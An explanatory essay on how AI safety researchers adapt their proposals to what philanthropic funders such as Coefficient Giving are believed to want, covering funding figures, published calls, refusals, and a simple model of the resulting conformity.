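# How AI safety researchers adapt their work to what funders are thought to want

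## Who pays for AI safety research and what tailoring means

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. It includes tests of current models, pure mathematics and work on government policy. The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, though many of the numbers are guesses based on organisations' websites. Commenters objected that the estimate counts people at organisations known for AI safety, and so misses academics who do similar work under another name.

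AI companies and governments employ some AI safety researchers directly. Nonprofit groups, independent researchers and some university laboratories depend on grants, and a handful of philanthropic funders supply most of that money. Applicants therefore have good reason to wonder what those funders like. Researchers tailor their work when they change how they describe it, what they study or what they publish because of what they believe a funder favours.

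### The funders in 2026

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises other wealthy donors. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit interested in AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and since 2026 from Moskovitz as well. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the major new funder.

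The fullest set of figures is in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a small funding platform, and last updated on 1 November. Many of them are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Staff | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 | Forecast by one of its grantmakers |
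| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 | Estimate from grants in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 | Target in hiring material, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 | Upper limit, covering other causes too |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 | Target in a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | 10 | Published results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 | Its own forecast for its first round |
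| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | 1 | Private communications to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | 1 | Extrapolation from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | 2 | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 | Extrapolation from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 | Money left by its predecessor |

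The staff numbers are also rough. Coefficient's 75 consists of 43 people on AI-focused grant teams plus a share of its operations and communications staff, and Longview's 18 is about half its employees.

The last row matters more to individual researchers than its size suggests. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026. Through 2024 the older fund gave away $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, many to people working alone, but in 2025 it made 20 grants. BlueDot, which began as a training organisation, has taken over part of that role and had made almost 1,300 small grants by November 2026.

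What counts as AI safety changes the totals a good deal. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion on track for 2026, all for technical safety, security and building up the field. August 2026 alone brought $352 million, as much as the whole of the year before. Manifund's $409 million for 2025 is higher because it adds up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds with a different scope, and those lists are incomplete. A narrow definition produces a far smaller number. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million. (Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI, as the article disclosed.)

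On that narrow definition, governments look like large funders. The UK launched its Alignment Project with £15 million, which the same article contrasted with £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the country's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has recruited more than 100 technical staff, runs the Alignment Project and gives outside researchers up to £1 million each through it. By February 2026 the project's funding had passed £27 million and supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). About £5.6 million of it came from OpenAI.

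AI companies' spending on safety research goes mostly to their own staff, and there is no reliable total for that spending. The 2025 field survey's rough guess was 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but these figures are probably well out of date. The companies' grants to outsiders have been modest by comparison. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of grants totaling just over $5 million from a fund run by the companies' industry body. Manifund reports that the fund now appears to be winding down.

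The OpenAI Foundation may change that picture. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. These cover the safety of AI models, but also cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and protection against engineered pandemics. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients or a way to apply.

### How concentrated the money is

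In January 2025 Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (republished by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours) that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. He wrote that even organisations Good Ventures was willing to fund often got 80 per cent of their budget from one donor. He guessed that groups in categories Open Philanthropy had stopped funding, or did not fully fund, had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He had just served as a recommender in an SFF round, and he estimated that the bar there was 1.5 to 3 times higher for these groups than for others.

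When Manifund's figures are added up, Coefficient accounts for about 72 per cent of the listed giving in 2025 and about 54 per cent of what funders expect to give in 2026. Overlaps and missing entries make both percentages rough, but Coefficient's share is fairly clearly falling. It has more than doubled its giving, but the other funders' combined giving has grown even faster. Grantees may notice less change than the percentages imply. An organisation that loses a $5 million Coefficient grant can now apply to more funders, but few could replace the whole sum, and several, including Macroscopic and Astralis, mostly find their own grantees and discourage unsolicited proposals.

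There are also fewer donors than the number of funders suggests. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, and he is among the backers of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient is slowly diversifying its sources of money. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed across all causes in 2025. For tailoring, though, who judges the application matters more than who supplies the money. SFF uses a dozen part-time recommenders to direct money from Moskovitz, and their tastes may differ from those of Coefficient's staff.

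Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. He considers funding too concentrated if nobody else could become a grantee's majority funder when the main one left, and he thinks this is true for many grantees. He describes attending strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is first-hand testimony that organisations try to guess what a funder wants, but Lewars advises donors across several causes and does not say which field the meetings concerned. He also acknowledges that he runs an advisory business and a fund that would gain from a less concentrated market.

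He also takes the case for concentrated funding seriously. When many funders act independently, a harmful project needs only one backer, even if all the others would have refused. New foundations may also hire from the same small pool, so applicants would face more funders with much the same preferences. The second point seems to me the stronger reason to doubt that new money alone will reduce tailoring.

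Much more philanthropic money may become available. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would provide roughly $40 billion annually across all causes, not only AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies. Applicants would also have to guess what a new group of donors wants, many of them current or former employees of the companies under study.

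### Hits-based giving

Coefficient's philosophy of grantmaking gives unusual weight to individual judgment. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of two people who then signed off on grants at Open Philanthropy, argued for what he called hits-based giving. This approach compares projects by expected value, the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability. A $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths then ranks equal to one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky was willing to back work more than 90 per cent likely to fail because he thought a few enormous successes would make up for the failures. Such a funder cannot insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because the best long shots will usually have neither. A large committee should not make the decisions either, since compromise tends to produce defensible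 choices and seldom extraordinary ones. Karnofsky wanted the best-informed person on each cause largely to determine its grants. When neither evidence nor consensus is required, a lot depends on that person's taste, meaning their sense of which unlikely ideas are promising.

Coefficient still works much this way. A typical grant in 2026 needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organisation once approved $10 million for an institute 12 days after first speaking with its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. In May 2026, a Coefficient grantmaker who was recruiting colleagues wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

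In principle, this philosophy should discourage tailoring. Karnofsky's ideal grantee has an unusual approach that few people appreciate, and receives money with few or no strings attached. A proposal built to match the funder's existing views is nearly the opposite. But according to the 2026 recruiting post, grantmakers also often steer and reshape proposals, and increasingly they identify a gap themselves and look for someone to fill it. An applicant who suspects that the grantmaker already has a list of wanted projects has an obvious reason to propose something that might be on it.

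### Three forms of tailoring, and two things that resemble it

Ruth, an invented researcher, works on agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on idealised agents, done largely without experiments on current AI models. She wants to spend a year on a theorem about when an agent that can rewrite its own code will keep its original goals. She believes the main funder prefers evaluations, which test what AI models can do or tend to do, especially dangerous things.

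In her first application, Ruth keeps the theorem as planned but presents it as groundwork for testing whether language models resist changes to their goals. This is *reframing*, which means changing only the description of the work.

The application fails. The next year, in a case of *project substitution*, she shelves the theorem, which she still considers the best work she could do, and gets the grant by proposing a set of tests for language models instead.

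While building her tests, she discovers that a well-known evaluation by another of the funder's grantees does not measure what its name suggests. She drafts a write-up of the problem but doesn't share it, because her own grant is up for renewal in the spring and she is afraid of losing it. This is an example of *self-censorship*, which means withholding a proposal, result or criticism for fear of losing present or future funding.

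Tailoring requires only that Ruth act on a belief about what the funder favours, and she may be wrong about that at every step. If the grantmaker would happily have paid for the theorem, the field has lost it through a misunderstanding. Her belief may also be accurate, for instance because a grantmaker has told her to add experiments. She is still tailoring if she adds them for the money.

A field can drift towards evaluations without anyone behaving like Ruth. Under *selection*, the funder chooses people who already hold the favoured view. Ruth might instead apply with her theorem, get nothing and leave for a software job, while the grant goes to someone who has always wanted to build evaluations. Hits-based giving makes selection quite likely, since it relies on grantmakers backing people whose judgment they trust. Karnofsky conceded that such a funder risks ending up in an intellectual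 bubble. He proposed disclosing relationships and seeking out counterarguments, but thought that avoiding the risk altogether would mean giving up too many good grants.

Under *persuasion*, Ruth changes her plans because she reads the funder's reasons for preferring evaluations and finds them convincing. Money may have drawn her attention to those reasons.

From outside, all of these histories end with more evaluations and fewer theorems. They would lead to different work if a donor gave every researcher now in the field five years' salary without conditions. Ruth would go back to her theorem if she had tailored her work, but would carry on with evaluations if she had been persuaded. Under selection, the funded researchers would also carry on with evaluations, and nobody would write the theorem because the person who wanted to had already left the field.

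Tailoring, selection and persuasion therefore call for different responses. Unconditional money, or a believable assurance that the funder wants theorems, would help with tailoring. Neither would do much about selection, which calls for grantmakers with different tastes and funding for people whom current grantmakers reject. Persuasion may need no remedy if the funder's argument is sound; otherwise, someone needs to publish a better one. A funder who mistook persuasion for tailoring could end up paying researchers to return to ideas they had dropped for good reasons.

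## How applicants work out what funders want

Ruth might have come to believe that the main funder prefers evaluations by reading a published call, looking through past grants, drawing a conclusion from a rejection, or talking to a friend who knows a grantmaker. Some of these are much better evidence than others. The rejection is probably the weakest, but it is often the only one addressed to her.

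### Published calls

A request for proposals (RFP) is a public call in which a funder names the research it wants to pay for. It is the clearest statement of preference an applicant can get, and technical researchers have not always had one. Some time before 2025, Asya Bergal, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker speaking for herself, said that the organisation had no open applications for most technical safety work. It still funded people it found by other means, and only one of her colleagues worked on technical grants full-time.

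Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, with more available if enough good applications arrived. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest and could send several. Open Philanthropy put a star beside its eight favourite areas and a dagger beside three for which it would set a high bar. It encouraged anyone considering more than one area to avoid those marked with a dagger and ideally choose one with a star.

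| Group of research areas | Areas | Starred | Dagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Half the stars are in adversarial machine learning, where one team tries to make an AI system follow its safety rules and another looks for cases where it breaks them. Both areas in the last group have daggers. These areas are conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

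Ruth's theorem about self-modifying agents has no obvious place among the 21 areas. The closest is probably the area for new approaches, which is marked with a dagger. She could reasonably conclude that experiments on current models would be easier to fund. But further down the same document, Open Philanthropy wrote that making superhuman systems safe seems to require fundamental research towards a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. If she had started there, she might have thought her theorem was just what the funder wanted.

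The daggers are also hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy warned that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking of importance. A high bar might therefore mean that the staff think a topic matters less, that they find proposals on it hard to judge, or that they expect many weak ones. Ruth would want to know which, because if the staff find the work hard to judge, she can keep the theorem and ask a respected mathematician to vouch for it. She has a reason to drop it only if the funder thinks it isn't worth much.

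The markings differed between two versions of the list. Open Philanthropy also posted a guide to the 21 areas on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, where the area for new approaches to superintelligence had no dagger. This may have been an editing slip, but someone who read only the forum version would have thought the funder was neutral about some of the most speculative work on its list.

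The guide was far more detailed than a list of topics and included around a hundred example projects. One starred area concerned jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent. Proposals in this area had to study models that competently pursue a forbidden goal, rather than models that get confused or make mistakes. The staff preferred work on AI agents, and they cared more about inputs that trigger bad behaviour by accident than about deliberate attacks. A newcomer can learn a lot from this detail, and Open Philanthropy explicitly invited people who had barely thought about the topics. The examples also make it easy to write a proposal that closely follows one of them.

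Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was for funding. If many applicants chose a starred area because the star marked it as a preference, the applications would overstate how many people wanted to do that work anyway. The organisation said it would give priority to projects in the 21 listed areas. It also expected to fund some projects outside them, but applicants could not tell how many.

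Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* in 2026 to find founders for ambitious AI safety initiatives. The 2025 call was open to everything from a few months of computing costs to a new research institute, but Project Tailwind is for people who want to take charge of a whole problem, and its home page refers to critical, unsolved problems "that no one owns". A funder can look for founders through one call and pay individual researchers through another, so this programme alone doesn't show that Coefficient has lost interest in individual researchers. But a researcher who wants to spend a quiet year working alone on a proof could easily conclude that it has.

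The emphasis on founders fits Coefficient's growing use of "active grantmaking", where staff start from a gap instead of an application. In a 2026 discussion about recruitment, one grantmaker said this includes outlining a new organisation before headhunting someone to run it. Applicants then have to guess both which subjects are welcome and how closely their idea matches the outline.

### Lists of past grants

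Past grants are better evidence than a call for proposals in one respect, because they show what a funder actually paid for. But lists of grants leave out failed applications, so they don't show how likely each kind of proposal was to succeed. Suppose a funder's list shows ten grants for evaluations and one for theory. An applicant would probably take this as a preference for evaluations. But if 200 people had proposed evaluations and only two had proposed theory, the success rate would have been 5 per cent for evaluations and 50 per cent for theory. The list also depends on what earlier applicants believed about the funder, because those beliefs influenced who applied.

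Lists can also be out of date by the time people read them. When someone in the recruitment discussion suggested that some good organisations could use more money, the Coefficient grantmaker replied that in some cases Coefficient might have just approved a very large grant and the news had not spread yet.

A grant does not mean that the funder agrees with the recipient. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy, published a post shortly after the November 2024 US elections to correct misconceptions about the organisation. He wrote that his team had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks. An applicant who treats the grant list as a guide to acceptable opinions will be more cautious than necessary.

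It can also be unclear whose preferences a grant reflects. Muehlhauser's team advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures, each with its own restrictions. One commenter replied that this mattered little, because Good Ventures supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. The commenter offered to bet that the figure for 2024 was above 90 per cent, but conceded that it could be substantially lower in AI governance. The two were discussing different totals, and an applicant for a policy grant would have needed the policy figure.

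### Refusals

Muehlhauser wrote in his post that people couldn't infer from a rejection why Open Philanthropy had declined to fund someone, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. His team turned down the vast majority of opportunities it came across. Very often it thought the work was good or important, but another funder was a better fit or the team had other priorities that quarter. For example, a policy group outside the United States might do better with local donors.

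One refusal is weak evidence of what a funder wants. Suppose an applicant thinks there is an even chance that a funder is closed to theory and rejects all of it. Otherwise, the funder is open to theory but rejects 90 per cent of all proposals. After one refusal, the probability that the funder is closed rises from 50 per cent to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent. Refusals of three unrelated theory proposals would raise it to 58 per cent, and ten would raise it to 74. A single acceptance would show that the funder was open. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any funder that rejects most applicants. Ten theorists could therefore learn more by comparing their refusals than any of them could alone, provided their proposals were good enough to have had a chance.

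The standard for funding also changes. At the Long-Term Future Fund, grantmakers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average was high enough. The threshold was historically between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9, so a proposal that scored 2.6 could have been funded before the rise and rejected after it, even if grantmakers thought no less of it. Grantmakers may also have information they cannot publish. The Coefficient grantmaker in the 2026 discussion mentioned having specific information that made some organisations funded by SFF look less promising.

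"Says nothing" exaggerates slightly, since even Ruth's first refusal changed the odds a little. Muehlhauser was well placed to know the real reasons but had an obvious interest in discouraging speculation about them. The same commenter thought most criticisms of Open Philanthropy's funding were basically accurate if read as claims about what Good Ventures would pay for. Outsiders could not check either claim without seeing the reasons for individual decisions.

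### One group's refusals

The fullest public record of an applicant trying to interpret refusals comes from Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. In 2025 he announced that CAIP had been unable to get money from its traditional donors and would close within 30 days unless it found more. It did stop operating, and he could no longer pay any staff. His account is that of a rejected applicant, but he published the main letters he received and sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders a week before posting it. Several people at those funders corrected factual errors.

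Green-Lowe complained that he had built up his organisation, CAIP, without learning the standard it had to meet. He did not know how many meetings with congressional staff or changes to draft laws would have justified about $2 million in funding. If the funder had made its expectations clear in 2023, he wrote, he might have turned the money down or refocused CAIP's work to meet them. He would have welcomed the chance to adapt to the funder's wishes, and he wanted funders to publish scoring rubrics.

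Funders varied a good deal in how much they explained their refusals to CAIP. Longview praised CAIP's work but said it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard letter in March 2024, saying it had too many applications to give feedback. Macroscopic wrote that it had consulted its advisers and decided against a grant. One SFF recommender admitted that they mainly deferred to people in Washington.

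Open Philanthropy's letter was more informative than Muehlhauser's general warning would suggest. In it, Open Philanthropy described an "especially high bar" for CAIP's type of nonprofit, which can lobby but whose donors get no tax deduction in the United States. It praised CAIP's development of policy ideas, but doubted its political skill and found its lobbying record too weak to make a compelling case. Green-Lowe objected that the letter included no scores or benchmarks, and that he could find no discussion of three of the six considerations Open Philanthropy had published for governance grants. That is fair, but an applicant could still have learned something from Open Philanthropy's remark that an ordinary nonprofit could do the things CAIP did well. Someone determined to win the next grant might have taken this as advice to give up lobbying and become a research group, whether or not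 Open Philanthropy meant it that way.

The Long-Term Future Fund had sent a form letter, and when Green-Lowe asked people there for their reasons, he got three different answers. One had a general sense that political advocacy was unpromising and that CAIP was not producing the right results. Another did not know enough about CAIP to have a strong view. A third worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might wipe out humanity.

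People close to CAIP did not agree on an explanation either. Green-Lowe said at first that he was still confused, but after a commenter suggested that a co-founder's early departure had put donors off, he came to think this was a large part of the reason. Another commenter wondered whether hostile press coverage had contributed. A former CAIP employee began writing about the closure believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but later decided this was too strong. People familiar with the funding world had told the employee that CAIP's own problems mattered more, especially hiring too quickly. Depending on which theory it accepts, a new group will switch from advocacy to research or just hire more slowly.

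The funders had reasons for being vague. One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that groups would game explicit targets, for instance by booking hundreds of meetings with unimportant staffers. A Long-Term Future Fund manager said the fund deliberately included people with different principles and so had no universal criteria to publish. The manager's own principles were scattered across years of online comments and would be "kind of a pain" to put together. In the comments on Green-Lowe's post, Oliver Habryka, who had worked with the fund, pointed to a shortage of staff. He wrote that few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers, and that checking a part-time recruit's judgment takes as long as checking a full-time recruit's.

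The staffing problem explains short letters better than it explains missing criteria, since a fund has to write criteria only once. The fund had tried once to give this kind of guidance by publishing sample lists of the grants it would make with budgets of different sizes. The lists showed applicants roughly which projects would narrowly miss out on funding. Green-Lowe noticed that most of the 20 examples involved academic-style research and none seemed to be for direct political advocacy, but he could not tell whether the fund had ruled advocacy out or had not thought of an example.

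### The Good Ventures withdrawal

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy shared the news on an effective altruism forum and apologised to the affected grantees, who had already heard privately.

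Other readers could tell that Good Ventures expected to keep increasing its giving and planned no exit from any whole focus area, and that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that needed much of Good Ventures' limited attention. Berger gave one example of a new area that would not be funded, research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. But the post did not list the sub-causes that would lose funding. A commenter pieced together a partial list that included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and possibly gene editing. Another thought the money was moving from animals to AI, until someone replied that the farm animal welfare budget was unchanged and that some of the affected work was on the AI side. AI safety researchers now knew that some work in their field had become harder to fund, but digital minds research was the only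 affected area they could identify.

Applicants also could not easily work out what Good Ventures wanted from its reasons for pulling back. Many commenters assumed that the foundation was protecting its reputation. Moskovitz joined the discussion and called this too narrow, because energy, attention, stress and political influence were limited too. He said the foundation had pulled back where it had low conviction and saw a high potential for pain, neither of which an applicant can look up. When asked for more detail about specific decisions, he declined, saying that more information gave critics more to attack, and wrote, "I'll choose to be less legible instead." He had already retracted part of an earlier answer because every reader seemed to have misunderstood it.

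Rumour and official statements can both mislead applicants about whether funders support conservative policy work. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, had inferred from things they had heard that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre. The commenter predicted that grantees would avoid the political right to protect their funding. Muehlhauser appeared to contradict this in his post, where he called policy work for conservative audiences especially urgent and said that his team regularly recommended such projects "to several funders". A reader noticed that he hadn't named Good Ventures and asked whether that meant anything.

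Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, though he said the boundaries were fuzzy and the rumour greatly overstated them. He added that other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and that his team had found only a few good projects despite years of searching. A commenter disputed this, arguing that he had not met most of the people who could do such work. Many readers of Muehlhauser's original post would probably have missed the restriction.

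According to an update on 1 October 2025, Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. For the time being, it would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term prospects. Open Philanthropy hoped to publish clearer boundaries later and did not think the change was huge in practice, since it increasingly worked with other donors. But a researcher who had left digital minds for a more fundable subject in the summer of 2024 would by then have spent more than a year on the new subject.

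### Private conversation

Applicants can clear up much of this by asking a grantmaker what a dagger means, whether a closed area might reopen, and what would have changed a decision. Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him several times from building programmes that would bring in other funders. He had picked this up mostly from casual conversations with its staff and others. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that this might have happened. People outside those conversations could not have known that such work was unwelcome, or checked whether Habryka had understood correctly.

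Private information is often wrong too. An applicant may mistake one employee's opinion for the organisation's policy, and Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI staff disagreed a good deal about which grants were good enough. After Good Ventures withdrew from some areas, an anonymous commenter claimed, citing private sources, that Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer look for outside money for them. Berger replied that the organisation was open to funding those areas with a new donor and planned to do more to find one. The commenter had heard otherwise from former grantees and suggested there might have been a serious miscommunication.

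Professional grantmakers also misjudge what other funders want. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, received money from Open Philanthropy. Its leadership reported several conversations with fund managers who thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in their decisions. Both the leader involved and the Open Philanthropy grantmaker responsible for EA Funds thought this unnecessary. Green-Lowe's experience suggests that applicants who can question a fund manager may still not get a full explanation. One fund manager he questioned, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, repeatedly offered to write up his objections in more detail but never did.

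Still, people who know grantmakers have an advantage, and active grantmaking probably increases it. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) recommends that approach but adds that most great ideas come from a grantmaker's network. The pool of grantmakers is small, perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide according to a 2026 recruiting post. Green-Lowe checked the public profiles of AI safety grantmaking staff at five funders and found essentially nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism. Researchers in the same social circles can meet several of these people without trying, while an academic in another country may never meet one.

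Insiders can tailor their work more skilfully, and sometimes they can avoid tailoring it at all. A friend at the funder might tell Ruth that the dagger is there because nobody on the team can check a proof, and that a letter from a good mathematician would solve the problem. She would send the letter and keep her theorem. An applicant with an equally good theorem but no friend at the funder would see only the dagger, and might spend the next year building evaluations instead.

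## Why guessing at preferences produces conformity

Ruth can end up building evaluations simply because she wants to do valuable work and can do only what somebody will pay for, even if she is neither timid nor cynical.

### A model of the choice

Suppose Ruth gives each possible project a value, v, for how good she thinks it would be, and guesses the probability, p, that a funder would pay for it. A project without money doesn't happen, so she proposes the one with the highest expected value, p × v. Project A, the theorem, has a value of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of funding. Project B, a set of tests for language models, has a value of 6 and a 40 per cent chance. The expected value is 1.0 for A and 2.4 for B, so Ruth proposes B, although she thinks it is little more than half as valuable as A.

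She would accept a much worse trade than this. With the same probabilities, she would choose the tests as long as she valued them above 2.5. But she would keep the theorem if she put its chance of funding above 24 per cent, even if she still thought the funder preferred the tests. Her decision could depend on whether she believes the figure is 20 or 25 per cent, and applicants rarely have good enough evidence to tell which is right.

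Ruth may well be right that unusual work has worse odds. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores.

More funders would help. If n funders decide independently and each says yes with probability p, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n.

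| Funders | Chance for A | A's expected value | Chance for B | B's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.00 | 40% | 2.40 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.71 | 78% | 4.70 |
| 6 | 47% | 4.69 | 95% | 5.72 |
| 8 | 57% | 5.70 | 98% | 5.90 |
| 9 | 61% | 6.13 | 99% | 5.94 |

The theorem becomes the better proposal only once there are nine funders. By then the tests are almost certain to get funding, so another funder adds almost nothing to their chances, while the theorem's chances are still rising. With enough funders, Ruth can propose the project she values most.

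AI safety researchers have few funders to apply to. Only six of the 13 funders in Manifund's directory take general applications, and those six expect to give about 8 per cent of the listed total in 2026. Coefficient Giving has open calls, but they may not cover work aimed at proving a theorem.

Adding funders helps the theorem only if their tastes differ. If they all share one taste, the score stays at 2.4 to 1.0 however many there are. If there is a 50 per cent chance that they all think alike, and they otherwise decide independently, the theorem needs 13 funders instead of nine. If the chance that they all think alike is above about 74 per cent, no number of funders is enough.

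The table assumes that applying takes no effort and that one grant pays for the whole project, and both assumptions favour the theorem. Suppose Ruth applies to one funder at a time, stops when she gets a grant, and loses 0.1 of value on each application, a hundredth of what the theorem is worth to her. With nine funders, she would expect to send about six applications for the theorem but only two or three for the tests. The tests then have the higher expected value again, 5.69 against 5.51, and the theorem needs a tenth funder to overtake them. The real loss per application may be larger. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an announcement of shared software for funders, describes applicants filling in slightly different forms for five funders who all ask the same questions.

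Needing more than one grant makes a bigger difference. If each project needs money from two of the nine funders, the tests beat the theorem by 5.58 to 2.25, and the theorem doesn't overtake them until there are 20 funders. A person who needs a year's salary can often manage with one grant, but an organisation that has to replace a large donor with several small ones can't, so it has a stronger reason to choose safe projects.

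The model does leave out one thing in the theorem's favour, which is whatever Ruth would lose by moving to a less familiar subject.

### Agreeing with the person who judges the work

Funders rely on researchers to tell them which ideas are promising, and guessing at funders' preferences can also distort that information. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how this happens in firms where superiors judge employees subjectively. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can work to estimate it, and harder work makes the estimate more accurate. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can reward hard work only by paying the employee more when the two estimates are close.

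Rewarding an employee for matching the boss's opinion encourages honest reporting as long as the employee knows nothing about that opinion. The boss is trying to estimate the truth too, so the employee's best guess at the truth is also the best guess at what she thinks. Once the employee gets a hint of her opinion, the two guesses differ, and the employee is rewarded for guessing what she thinks.

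Suppose a grantmaker wants to rate how promising theory is from 0 to 100. The grantmaker's own impression is 40. Ruth's estimate, based on her work, is 70 and deserves three times as much weight. If she reported it honestly, the grantmaker would combine the two and get 62.5. But Ruth wants her grant renewed and has heard that the grantmaker is sceptical, so she says 55. If the grantmaker takes this at face value, the combined estimate is about 51. If Ruth had known the grantmaker's figure and simply repeated it, the grantmaker would have stayed at 40 and felt surer of it, because an expert seemed to agree.

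A shrewd grantmaker would expect some shading, but couldn't correct for it without knowing what Ruth had heard and how much she trusted it. A report of 55 might come from someone who privately thinks 70, or from someone who has heard nothing and thinks 55.

The model fits AI safety research better the longer it takes to check the work against something other than opinion. Other people can run Ruth's tests and see fairly quickly whether they find a real flaw. But it may take years to learn whether a theorem about idealised agents was useful, so a grantmaker's impression will carry more weight when the grant comes up for renewal. The pressure to agree should be stronger in theoretical work than in experimental work. The boss in the model can also reward employees for agreeing with one another. Grantmakers do something similar when they ask a researcher's peers for references, which gives Ruth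 a reason to study her colleagues' opinions as well as the funder's.

Prendergast argued that a firm might do better to avoid incentive pay so that its employees stay honest. He also expected the desire to conform to make decisions more centralised. Philanthropy could develop in a similar way. A funder that learns little from agreeable proposals has a reason to choose the projects itself, and applicants then have even more reason to find out what it has in mind. (Active grantmaking has other explanations, including a shortage of good applications.)

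Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that firms can get both hard work and truthful reports from a worker by using what they called integrity contracts. Grants don't look much like these contracts. Funders usually make a yes-or-no decision before the applicant does most of the work, and the grant agreement offers nothing extra for well-founded disagreement.

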